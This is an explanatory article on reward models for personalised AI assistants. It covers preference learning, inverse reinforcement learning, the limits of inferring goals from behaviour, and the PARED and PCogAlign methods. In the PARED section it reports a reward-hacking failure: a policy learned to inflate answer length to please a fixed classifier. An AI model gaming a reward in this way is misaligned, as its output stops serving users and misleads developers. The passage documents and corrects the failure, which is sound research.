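# Action-based reward models for personalised AI: learning from what users do rather than what they say they prefer

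## Reward models, user actions and stated preferences

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's output, or picks the better of two outputs. Developers use it to train the system to produce output that scores well, or to select such output while the system runs. Most reward models for chatbots learn from stated preferences, which are judgements that people give on purpose, such as a rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. An action-based reward model scores output by what users do with it, such as accepting a suggested line of code or rewriting half of a drafted email, or by what a model expects them to do. Personalised alignment means fitting the system to one user's goals and needs instead of an average over users.

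Stated preferences are fairly clear but take effort to collect. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that users have to interrupt what they are doing to rate or compare answers, whereas a service logs clicks and copies anyway. Actions are harder to interpret, though, because someone can find an answer useful and never copy it.

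### Learning a score from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual way to train a reward model. A person sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, and adjust the parameters until the answers people chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

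The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 0.82. If the scores are equal, it is 0.5. The prediction depends only on the difference, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself, and adding ten points to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

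Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the recorded comparisons. In the example, this loss is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if they chose B, and the unexpected choice, B, changes the parameters much more. Lambert notes that even when both answers are wrong, the model can still learn from which one people found less bad.

### Using the score

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy, which is the model in training, writes answers; the reward model scores them; and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that wanders far from its starting point can find answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift. In the form that *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives, the policy receives

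r(x, y) − β (log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x))

for answer y to prompt x, where π is the current policy, π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that the policy has become ten times as likely to give loses 0.23 points.

In best-of-N selection, the system generates N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the language model, but the system has to generate N times as much text for each request.

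Developers can also use those top answers, selected by the reward model, for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Lambert reports that successful versions have generated 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. If developers generate too few, even the best answer may not be very good.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces r in the Bradley-Terry formula with β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), so an answer's reward reflects how much more likely the policy has become to give it. DPO is easier to run than reinforcement learning, but its loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. Lambert describes how training can make both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further, and it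 is unclear where the lost probability goes. DPO also needs pairs, so using a lone thumbs-up or a single accepted suggestion requires a different loss or some way of constructing the missing half of the pair.

### Users who disagree

The reward r(x, y) does not depend on who is judging. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another prefers the reverse. A shared reward model fits both preferences by scoring the two answers about equally, which satisfies neither user.

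An uneven split is worse for the smaller group. Suppose 80 per cent of users prefer the formal answer. The best-fitting difference in scores is then log 4, or about 1.39, because σ(1.39) is about 0.8. This difference matches the population's preferences exactly, but best-of-N selection always picks the answer with the higher score, so it would give everyone the formal answer, including the 20 per cent who prefer the other one.

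The remedy is to let the score depend on the user. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) write the personalised reward as r(x, y, u), where u is the user. The simplest version trains a separate reward model for each person; another puts a user ID in front of the prompt. Lee and colleagues use a less demanding form, reward factorisation, in which all users share a few basic scores and differ only in how they weight them. Suppose a long answer scores 3 for thoroughness and 0 for brevity, and a short one scores 1 and 2. A user who gives thoroughness a weight of 0.8 and brevity 0.2 scores the long answer 2.4 and the short one 1.2. With the weights swapped, the long answer gets 0.6 and the short one 1.8.

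Personalising reward models helps more when users disagree more. Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets and found that performance differed by up to 36 per cent between them when users strongly disagreed. In one dataset of eight simulated users, the majority's choice matched one user's on only 33 per cent of pairs. An individual reward model worked for that user where a shared one failed. On summaries of Reddit posts, the majority's choice matched each of five human annotators' choices 81 to 87 per cent of the time, and nearly all the methods performed similarly. Personalising also reduced accuracy on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20 per cent.

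A personal reward model also needs data from each user, and few people will sit through hundreds of comparisons. Lee and colleagues note that users in PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with language models, had an average of 5.7 conversations each. Ordinary use produces far more data than that, which is a major reason to learn from actions.

### Observed, predicted and agent actions

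The word "action" has three meanings in this literature, and papers do not always say which one they intend.

An observed action is something that a real user did for their own purposes and that a system recorded, such as editing a draft, accepting a suggestion, buying something or leaving. It is evidence about that person, though it is often ambiguous.

A predicted action is a model's prediction of what a user will do after receiving an output. Nobody has observed it, so it can be wrong in ways that a log of edits cannot. *Aligning VLM Assistants with Personalized Situated Cognition* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model around predicted actions and extends "action" to include feelings, so a child's "action" beside a broken swing includes becoming less worried.

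An agent action is a step that the AI system takes on the user's behalf, such as a click, a purchase or a call to a software tool. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) uses "action" in this sense, and splits the reward for a sequence of actions into one part for doing the task correctly and another for doing it the way the user prefers.

A single study can involve more than one of these. In *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), an AI research assistant proposed steps such as "Add a section on datasets" to nineteen computer scientists, who ticked the ones they wanted. Adding the section is an agent action. Ticking the step is something the user did, but it is less clear whether to call it an action or a judgement.

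### Where a judgement ends and an action begins

A useful test for telling user actions from stated preferences is whether the user would have done the same thing if nobody had been collecting feedback. Editing an email draft counts as an action because the user needs a better email and would have rewritten it anyway. Accepting a line of code counts for the same reason. A thumbs-up is meant to give a verdict and doesn't advance the user's task, so it counts here as a stated preference, even when large numbers of them come from everyday use. OpenAI used such data in an April 2025 update, which added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as a reward signal. Wang and colleagues instead classify "liking" as implicit feedback, along with copying and sharing.

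The ticks in *DRACULA* have features of both judgements and user actions. They resemble judgements because the researchers who gave them were paid to do so, but each tick also changed the report that the researcher then read. Balepur and colleagues call the record of past ticks revealed preferences and keep it separate from what the same people wrote about their tastes. Choosing one of several generated pictures is also both a judgement and an action if the user goes on to use the picture.

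Signals differ in whether they show a reward model which response the user rejected. A comparison between two responses does. Copying is less clear, because Wang and colleagues argue that a recorded copy requires both that the user liked the answer and that the user was disposed to copy it, so a missing copy may mean only that people rarely copy small talk. An edit provides both a rejected draft and a preferred revision. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry form for such pairs, assuming that users tend to edit towards text that an ideal policy would be more likely to write. That assumption will hold for many corrections, but it is doubtful when an edit adds a fact only the user knew.

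Stated preferences and actions can also directly contradict each other. Suppose a user writes in an assistant's settings that she likes thorough answers. The assistant offers a short and a long version of each reply, and week after week she pastes the short one into her work and leaves the long one unread. A reward model trained on her stated preference would push the assistant towards longer answers, while one trained on her actions would push it towards shorter ones.

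She may be wrong about what she prefers. She may also use the assistant mostly for quick emails and want the thorough version for a medical question, or she may be rushed and regret what she skipped. A choice model is a formula for how likely a person is to take each available action, given their goals and beliefs. It can use her clicks to estimate how likely each explanation is, but only if someone thought to include that explanation.

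Some evidence suggests that people's earlier choices predict their later ones better, on average, than their stated preferences do. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The agent correctly predicted 74 per cent of a later set of choices when it used the earlier choices, and 71 per cent when it used the written instructions. Two observed choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. However, the gap is small, and the instructions predicted better for about a quarter of the participants. The lottery choices were also unusually clear because every option and its odds were on the screen, which is seldom true for someone skimming an answer at work.

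### From revealed preference to language models

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the idea of inferring what people want from what they choose, without relying on what they report. Writers usually cite Paul Samuelson's work of the 1930s and 1940s for it. Later research found that stated and revealed preferences differ systematically. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the distinction to language models' own behaviour, attributes part of the difference to the fact that stated preferences tend to include ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers, while choices reflect context and trade-offs. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also studies the distinction in models, by making them perform the tasks they pick.

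Choices are also an imperfect measure of welfare. Ellis and Huang note that a limited number of choices is usually not enough to identify a preference. Lambert relays a more fundamental objection from development economics, that a person's choice does not establish which option was better.

Search engines made it routine to infer what users want from their clicks. Clicks were easy to record, and engineers treated a satisfied click as a success. *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (Li, de Rijke and colleagues, 2017) shows that this measure can miss differences between users. A child who searches for "panda" will probably click a picture, while an adult may prefer an encyclopedia article. If the results page offers both, each search counts as the same success. The paper instead proposes recovering a reward function from the sequence of a user's actions, and reports a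 trial on 4,694 visitor sessions from an archaeological museum. In the recovered reward functions, architecture had a negative weight for adults (−0.71) and a positive one for children (0.27). The experiment was preliminary and recovered rewards for age groups, not individuals.

RLHF for language models at first relied on annotators' deliberate comparisons, partly because there was little everyday use to learn from. Mass use has since produced logs like those search engines had. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the suggestion model in the code editor Cursor handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor released new versions of the model to users frequently throughout the day and trained on which suggestions they accepted or rejected.

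## Inferring goals and beliefs from actions

A log of accepted and rejected suggestions records what users did, but not why. A user who keeps choosing the short answer may want to save time, or may want to learn but be wrong about what the long answer contains. An assistant should treat these two cases differently, and a system needs a choice model to infer the reason from the action.

### The choice model

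The standard choice model makes an option exponentially more likely as its value rises:

P(a | s, goal) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Here s is the situation, a is an available action, and Q(s, a) is the total value that a person with this goal expects from the action, including what comes later. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the sum of exp(β · Q) over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a student can read a long or a short answer. The long one brings 3 in later understanding minus 1 for the effort of reading it, so its Q is 2. The short one brings 1 and takes no effort, so its Q is 1.

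β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β approaches infinity, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1 (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*). With two options and β at 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model with Q in place of r.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential form from the fairly modest assumption that the value of the option a person chooses is, on average, within some margin of the best. The formula above is the maximum-entropy distribution over choices under this assumption, meaning the one that assumes the least else about the person. A wider margin means a lower β.

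### From choices to goals

Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a high reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with observed behaviour and looks for the reward, or goal, that makes it likely. Bayesian IRL multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability that a person with that goal would have acted as the observed person did.

The user from the previous section who keeps pasting the short answer into her work might want to save time or to learn the subject. If she wants to save time, the short answer is worth 2 to her and the long one 1; if she wants to learn, these values are swapped. With β = 1, she picks the short answer with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73, if she wants to save time, and about 0.27 if she wants to learn. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, one short choice raises the probability that she wants to save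 time to 0.73. Each short choice multiplies the odds of that goal by e, about 2.7, so three in total make the odds about 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95.

The conclusion depends heavily on β. When β is 3, a single short choice raises the probability of "save time" to 0.95, because a more reliable chooser gives stronger evidence. When β is 0, both goals predict a short choice with probability 0.5, so no number of choices helps the system tell them apart. Setting β too high makes the system overconfident. If it assumes 3 when the user's real β is 1, three short choices raise the probability of "save time" to 0.9999.

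The system can also work without a list of candidate goals, by finding the values that make the whole record of choices most likely. If the user picks the short answer nine times out of ten, the best-fitting gap between the values of the two answers is log 9, about 2.2, when β is 1. A gap of 1.1 with β at 2 fits equally well, because the formula uses only the product of the gap and β. The record therefore doesn't show whether the user has weak preferences and chooses carefully or has strong preferences and chooses carelessly.

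When there are many situations and actions, researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features and fit the weights. Li, de Rijke and colleagues did this for their museum visitors, using 14 features, 72 situations and eight actions, one for each topic. Some of the features recorded whether an object came first, second or third in its display. Adults' weights for the three positions were nearly equal (0.62, 0.66 and 0.62), while children's were 0.94 for the first object and 0.71 and 0.74 for the others. The researchers attribute this to most children looking only at the objects in front. This is plausible, but it would mean the method recorded a difference in attention as a difference in reward. The fitted weights don't separate what children wanted from how long they could concentrate.

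### When a false belief fits just as well

The same problem arises in the example of the short answers. Add a third hypothesis: the user wants to learn, but wrongly believes that long answers are padding. She expects the long answer to teach her no more than the short one, which is worth 1, and it costs her 1 in effort, so she values it at 0. The gap is 1 in favour of the short answer, exactly as it is for someone who wants to save time. Both choose the short answer with probability 0.73. With equal priors and β at 1, the probabilities develop like this:

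| Hypothesis | Before | After 1 short choice | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to save time | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Wants to learn, knows what long answers contain | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Wants to learn, thinks long answers are padding | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

More choices of this kind will never distinguish the time-saver from the mistaken learner. If the developers had left out the mistaken learner, the system would have reported 95 per cent confidence in "save time" after three choices, with no sign that a possible explanation was missing.

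People often infer each other's goals and beliefs from their actions, and cognitive scientists have modelled how they do it. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) proposed that an observer has a rough model of how a person plans and uses it in reverse to infer the mental state behind an action. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* lists beliefs, preferences, costs, habits and intelligence among the things such models infer.

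The best-known test is in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017). Sixteen people watched short animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spots, and the student can see only the nearer one from his office. In one animation he walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find it round the corner, although no Mexican truck appears.

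The model reaches the same conclusion by considering beliefs and desires together. For a single action it computes

P(B, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) · P(B₁ | V, B₀) · P(V | S) · P(B₀, D, S)

where S is the real situation, V is what the student can see, B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after looking (together, B), D is his desires and A is his action. The first factor on the right is the choice model, with values that depend on what he believes and not on where the trucks really are. The second describes how he updates his beliefs, the third what is in his line of sight, and the fourth is the prior. A small cost for each step makes a detour informative, since nobody walks round a building for nothing.

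Across 73 scenarios, the model's estimates correlated with viewers' average judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the model assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. This matters for reward models because leaving out false beliefs also worsens the estimate of what someone wants. A simple rule based on the direction of movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77), but worse on desires (0.62).

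These figures measure agreement with human observers. The student was a triangle on a screen, with no desires to check against, so the experiment is evidence about how people interpret actions, not how often they are right. The scenes were also much simpler than ordinary computer use. PCogAlign, the reward model that Li, Zhou and colleagues built around predicted actions, estimates a user's beliefs and wants by prompting a language model rather than by this kind of calculation.

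Evans and colleagues built a model that accounts for both false beliefs and temptation, and compared its explanations of behaviour with people's. In one scene, a person takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. Perhaps he wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed, or perhaps he took the long way to avoid a doughnut shop. The three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same for the model and the participants. In another test, a person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. Allowing for temptation, the model gave a probability of 0.59 that he really preferred the café, and 54 per cent of participants (±7 points) thought he did.

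### Why behaviour alone is not enough

The tie between the time-saver and the mistaken learner is an instance of a general result, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). To isolate the problem, they assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

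Any observed behaviour is compatible with every reward function, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the same behaviour. An assistant that relies on behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Whatever it does, its shortfall from the best result will be at least half the largest possible shortfall under some compatible reward function.

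The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do when many theories fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and succeeds perfectly.
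- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do at each moment, and fails perfectly.

A short program can build each of these explanations from the behaviour itself. Any correct explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than these. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann mention anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and ask why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

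They argue for this last step without proving it, and the result also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since an artificial one could make any chosen explanation short. But another part of the argument doesn't need this step. Reversing both the true planner and the true reward describes a person who wants the opposite of what they really want and pursues it as badly as possible. This reversed explanation produces identical behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer. Even if the true explanation were the simplest, the reversed one would be almost as simple. In the running example, the reversed explanation is that the user wants to waste time and keeps failing.

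Nobody would take that user seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reason for dismissing her doesn't come from the data. They call such reasons normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share assumptions of this kind, and the food-truck model is in effect an attempt to write some of them down. The mirror image is easy to exclude by assuming that people are better than useless at getting what they want. The mistaken learner is harder to exclude because she is perfectly sensible, and an assumption strong enough to rule her out would often be false.

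### Assumptions about human error

One reply is to make weaker assumptions about people's mistakes than the standard choice model does. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn from data how a person plans. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This does not rule out a person who has the opposite goals and consistently acts against them, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

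They tested this on simulated people moving around small grids, with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. They scored each method by the reward a perfect planner would collect by acting on the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaged over twelve kinds of simulated person, assuming optimal behaviour scored 67 per cent and assuming the standard choice model scored 80. Learning how the person plans scored about 86 per cent when the method started from near-optimal behaviour and 90 when some goals were known. Without a near-optimal starting point or any known goals, the score fell to about zero, as the impossibility result would suggest.

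Shah and colleagues were nevertheless lukewarm about the approach. Their learned planner was a neural network that only approximated planning, and the approximation lost more accuracy than the flexibility gained. With a simulated person who was optimal, an exact planner scored 98 per cent and the network about 87. Their results across all twelve simulated people are more encouraging, because the exact planner averaged 72 per cent, less than the learned planners. Six of the twelve chose noisily, and the exact planner scored below 9 per cent on two of those and about 48 on two more. An exact planner can therefore do much worse than an approximate one when it makes the wrong assumptions about the person. All these results come from simulation, though, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

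### Varied situations and direct questions

Observing the person in more than one situation can also help. Even if the person is perfectly rational, their behaviour in one environment doesn't determine their reward, because many rewards would lead to the same behaviour there. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer who can choose the environments can recover the reward as far as is theoretically possible, with a fairly small number of experiments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two environments are typically enough if they differ suitably in the effects of actions or in how heavily the person discounts the future. The reward is then determined except for an added constant, which doesn't affect choices. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement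 Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition that is both necessary and sufficient for such a set of observations to be enough.

These theorems are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result because the theorems assume that the observer knows how the person turns goals into actions. In the 2021 result, the person follows a noisy choice model like the one above. If errors can take any form, observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because the impossibility result holds even when the observer knows how the person behaves in every environment.

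For the user with the short answers, the new situation has to affect her belief. Giving her more free time might not change anything, because a mistaken learner would still expect padding. Suppose instead that the assistant previews the worked examples in the long answer, and this corrects her belief. The mistaken learner now values the answers as any other learner does, and chooses the long one with probability 0.73. If the user chooses it after three short choices, the probability that she was a mistaken learner rises from 0.49 to 0.71, and the probability of "save time" falls to 0.26. If she picks the short answer again, the two figures are roughly reversed. A single choice after the preview is more useful here than any number of choices without it.

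Jeon and colleagues' general rule for picking such tests is to choose the one with the highest expected information gain. For telling the time-saver from the mistaken learner, another pair of answers without a preview has an expected gain of zero, while the preview has an expected gain of about 0.16 bits. In their own experiments with different kinds of feedback, demonstrations were the most informative while the system knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine adjustments.

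The assistant could also ask the learner whether she finds long answers useful. This takes little effort and will often work, but the assistant would have to interpret her reply, just as it interprets her other behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. If she sincerely but mistakenly replied "no, they're padding", the assistant would learn what she believes. It would need other evidence to find out whether the belief is true.

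### Different actions as choices from different options

So far the user has had two options, both of them visible. Most actions aren't like that. A person who rewrites a paragraph could have rewritten it in countless other ways, and a person who closes the window could have typed a complaint. Jeon and colleagues propose treating all such behaviour as reward-rational choice: the person picks, more or less reliably, the best option from some set, even if nobody ever laid the set out. To interpret an action, a system needs to know what the options were and what each one would mean for its own behaviour. The choice model then applies as before:

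P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

where C is the set of options, c is the chosen one, r is the reward and ψ translates an option into something the system could do. Their examples come from robots:

| What the person does | What they could have done | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two behaviours | Picked either one | The behaviour they picked |
| Demonstrates a task | Shown any possible behaviour | The behaviour they showed |
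| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it in any direction, or not at all | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Switches the robot off | Left it running | Stopping there, in preference to finishing the plan |
| Punishes the robot | Rewarded it | What they had expected, in preference to what it did |

A robot can learn what people want even from the state of a room. If a carpet lies on the shortest way to the door but has no footprints on it, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot can infer that it should too. The robot can also learn from which kind of feedback a person chooses, since someone who reaches for the off switch has decided that a small correction wouldn't be enough.

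To combine signals that are independent given the reward, the system multiplies their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind of signal. Suppose the user casually chooses the short answer three times, each with β at 1, and then says in a careful comparison, with β at 3, that the long answer is better. The evidence for "save time" and "learn the subject" cancels exactly, and the probability of each returns to 0.5. The relative weight of actions and stated preferences therefore depends on how reliable each is, and the formula takes that reliability, expressed as β, as given.

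Jeon and colleagues warn that a system that has to guess which options a user had can guess wrong. Suppose the long answer was below the edge of the screen and the user never saw it. The short answer was her only option, so her choice has probability 1 under every goal and is no evidence of which one she has. A system that assumes she saw both answers will still raise its probability for "save time" to 0.73 after one choice and 0.95 after three. This error comes from the developers' wrong assumption about what was on her screen, not from bias or faulty reasoning on her part.

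### PARED: a reward from demonstrations

This is hard to apply to a language model because someone who demonstrates a good answer has chosen it from all possible answers, and no computer can add up exp(β · r) over all of them. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, July 2026) avoids the sum with PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations). PARED trains a small classifier to tell demonstrations apart from the model's own answers, and uses the classifier's output as the reward.

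The classifier receives eight numbers for each answer instead of its text: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, five numbers describing the topic, and the length. It also uses their squares and the products of each pair. From these it computes D, the probability that the answer is a demonstration, and the reward is log D. With an ideal classifier, if a combination of features is twice as common among demonstrations as among the model's answers, D is 2/3 and the reward is −0.41; if it is equally common in both, D is 1/2 and the reward is −0.69. Because the features have names, a developer can look up which ones raise the reward.

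The main experiment used 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children, with a separate classifier for each audience. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each trained version against the original, and the win rates leave out ties:

| Training method | Starting from the original model | Starting after supervised fine-tuning |
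|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | – |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED did worse than plain supervised fine-tuning when used instead of it, but better when used after it. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED did better either way, at about 65 per cent against 58. After fine-tuning, its lead over DPO was small, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Its lead over the plain scores was larger, which suggests that learning how to weight helpfulness and harmlessness from the demonstrations helped. But the lead over the plain scores did not hold for a second model, Gemma 3-4B, where they reached 75.9 per cent after fine-tuning and PARED reached 61.8. In best-of-16 selection, the answer picked by PARED's reward beat a randomly chosen alternative 58 per cent of the time.

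Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, with instructions to write for one audience or the other, and a single AI judge decided the results. The rewards are for two known groups, not individuals. PARED also has no separate term for the demonstrator's mistakes, so if the answers for children were consistently too cautious, the classifier would treat the excess caution as part of the goal.

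The named features made it easy to find the cause of a training failure. In one version, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once and left it unchanged. Its weights on length showed that it had learned to treat longer answers as more likely to be demonstrations. During training, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (word fragments), while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier scored a demonstration above one of the policy's answers in only about 8 per cent of pairs. Refitting the classifier on the policy's recent answers kept their average length near 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1 to 85.8 per cent. Removing length from the features worked nearly as well, with win rates of 83.7 per cent using the unchanged classifier and 84.6 per cent using the refitted one.

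## A reward model that predicts what the user will do next

PARED can only learn if somebody has already written good answers for it to imitate. A developer who wants to personalise an assistant for a new kind of user may have no demonstrations, edits or record of earlier choices. PCogAlign, which Li and colleagues presented at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), uses predictions of the user's actions instead. Its reward model takes two possible answers, generates a description of what the user would do after each, and selects the answer with the better predicted action.

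The method is for vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a picture of a broken swing, which a child sends to an assistant with the question "Is it broken?" The child can see that it is, can't fix it, badly wants to play on it and isn't sure whether that is safe. A helpful answer reassures the child and suggests finding someone to mend the swing and staying off it until then. A father who works as a repairman can use technical advice on the repair, most of which would be useless to the child, along with guidance on looking after the child.

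### Maximising the chance of the best action

Li and colleagues write each case as s = (RS, v, q), where RS is the user's set of social roles, v is the image and q is the question. The assistant f, with parameters θ, gives the response r = f_θ(s). The inferred cognition c covers what the user makes of the scene, their physical and mental state, and what they think they should do next. If a* is the best action for this user, the aim is to find

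θ* = argmax_θ E_s [ P(a* | r = f_θ(s), c) ]

These parameters maximise the probability, averaged over the training cases, that the user takes the best action. "Action" includes feelings here, so a* for the child is both to move away from the swing and to worry less.

P(a | r, c) resembles the choice model from the previous section. But PCogAlign works forward from an assumed state of mind to an action, and it uses a language model's written prediction instead of a formula with Q and β.

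The objective counts only the best action and treats all others alike. Suppose one reply gives the child a 70 per cent chance of walking away calmly and a 30 per cent chance of climbing on the swing. Another gives a 60 per cent chance of walking away calmly and a 40 per cent chance of walking away still worried. The objective scores the first reply higher, though most parents would choose the second. A reward that gave each action its own value would avoid this, but someone would have to supply the values. PCogAlign needs only a*, which a model chooses on the user's behalf.

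### From a picture to a training example

PCogAlign first asks the VLM itself to estimate c and a*, using prompts that contain human-written examples. In one example, a child at home sends a picture of a burning power strip and asks for help. The analysis describes the child as panicking, with no clear plan, and gives the best action as finding an adult, getting away from the fire, calling the emergency services if possible and trying to stay calm. The VLM then writes the same kind of analysis for a new picture, such as the swing. Each estimate is a short text, with no indication of how likely it is to be wrong.

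Two "agents", each with its own prompt, then produce candidate answers. One reads c and a* and lists key points for helping this user to act and feel better. The other uses those points to rewrite the previous answer. They repeat this until there are six candidates, including the initial answer.

A reward model then chooses among the candidates. Nobody has rated any answers for these users, so Li and colleagues build the model's training pairs from what they call negative role sets. They take an answer the VLM wrote for someone with a different role in the same place and label it as the worse one. For a fireman visiting a museum, the worse answer might be one written for a museum guide. For the child at the swing, it could be the technical advice written for the repairman.

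This is cheap because it needs no human labels. The assumption is reasonable for the child and the repairman, but it is weaker for people whose needs overlap. A teacher and a librarian who photograph the same leaking school ceiling might both need to know whom to call, and the label would then penalise a good answer. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) describes a multimodal judge that instead relies on human labels, earning +1 when its preferred answer matches the label and −1 when it does not.

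The reward model starts as another copy of the VLM. Its input contains the user's roles, the question, the inferred cognition and two answers, A and B. Li and colleagues train it by supervised fine-tuning to write three things in order: what the user does after reading A, what the user does after reading B, and which answer leads to better behaviour and feelings. Every pair appears in the training data in both orders, so that the model doesn't learn to favour whichever answer comes first. *Beyond Reward Scoring* also uses both orders, and adds a bonus only if the judge is right both times.

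The reward model chooses among the six candidates in five comparisons, each time comparing the current best answer with the next one and keeping the winner. It produces verdicts without scores, so it can't show how much better the winner is. Its verdicts could also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and then the final winner would depend on the order of comparison.

Finally, Li and colleagues fine-tune the assistant to reproduce the winning answer r* by minimising −log P(r* | s). The finished assistant receives the user's roles, the picture and the question, and answers without writing out predicted actions, so personalisation adds little computation to each request.

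Li and colleagues state that the parameters minimising this loss also solve the original objective. That would follow if r* were the best of all possible responses and the assistant learned to reproduce it exactly. In practice, a fallible judge picks r* from six candidates, so the fine-tuned assistant can at best approximate the solution.

### Twenty role sets and 18,000 pictures

To test the method, Li and colleagues needed users who differed in known ways. They borrowed the idea of a role set from sociology and described each user by five roles in five places. One user is a father at home, a fireman in the community, a visitor at the museum, a passenger at the airport and a customer in a shop. They defined 32 roles in eight kinds of place and chose 20 combinations from the 6,300 they calculated were theoretically possible.

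The resulting benchmark, PCogAlignBench, has about 12,000 training items and 6,000 test items. Each consists of a role set, a picture and a question. OpenAI's GPT-4o described scenes that each user might encounter, and Li and colleagues used these descriptions as search terms to find pictures online. GPT-4o then proposed several questions for each picture and selected one, so none of the questions came from real users.

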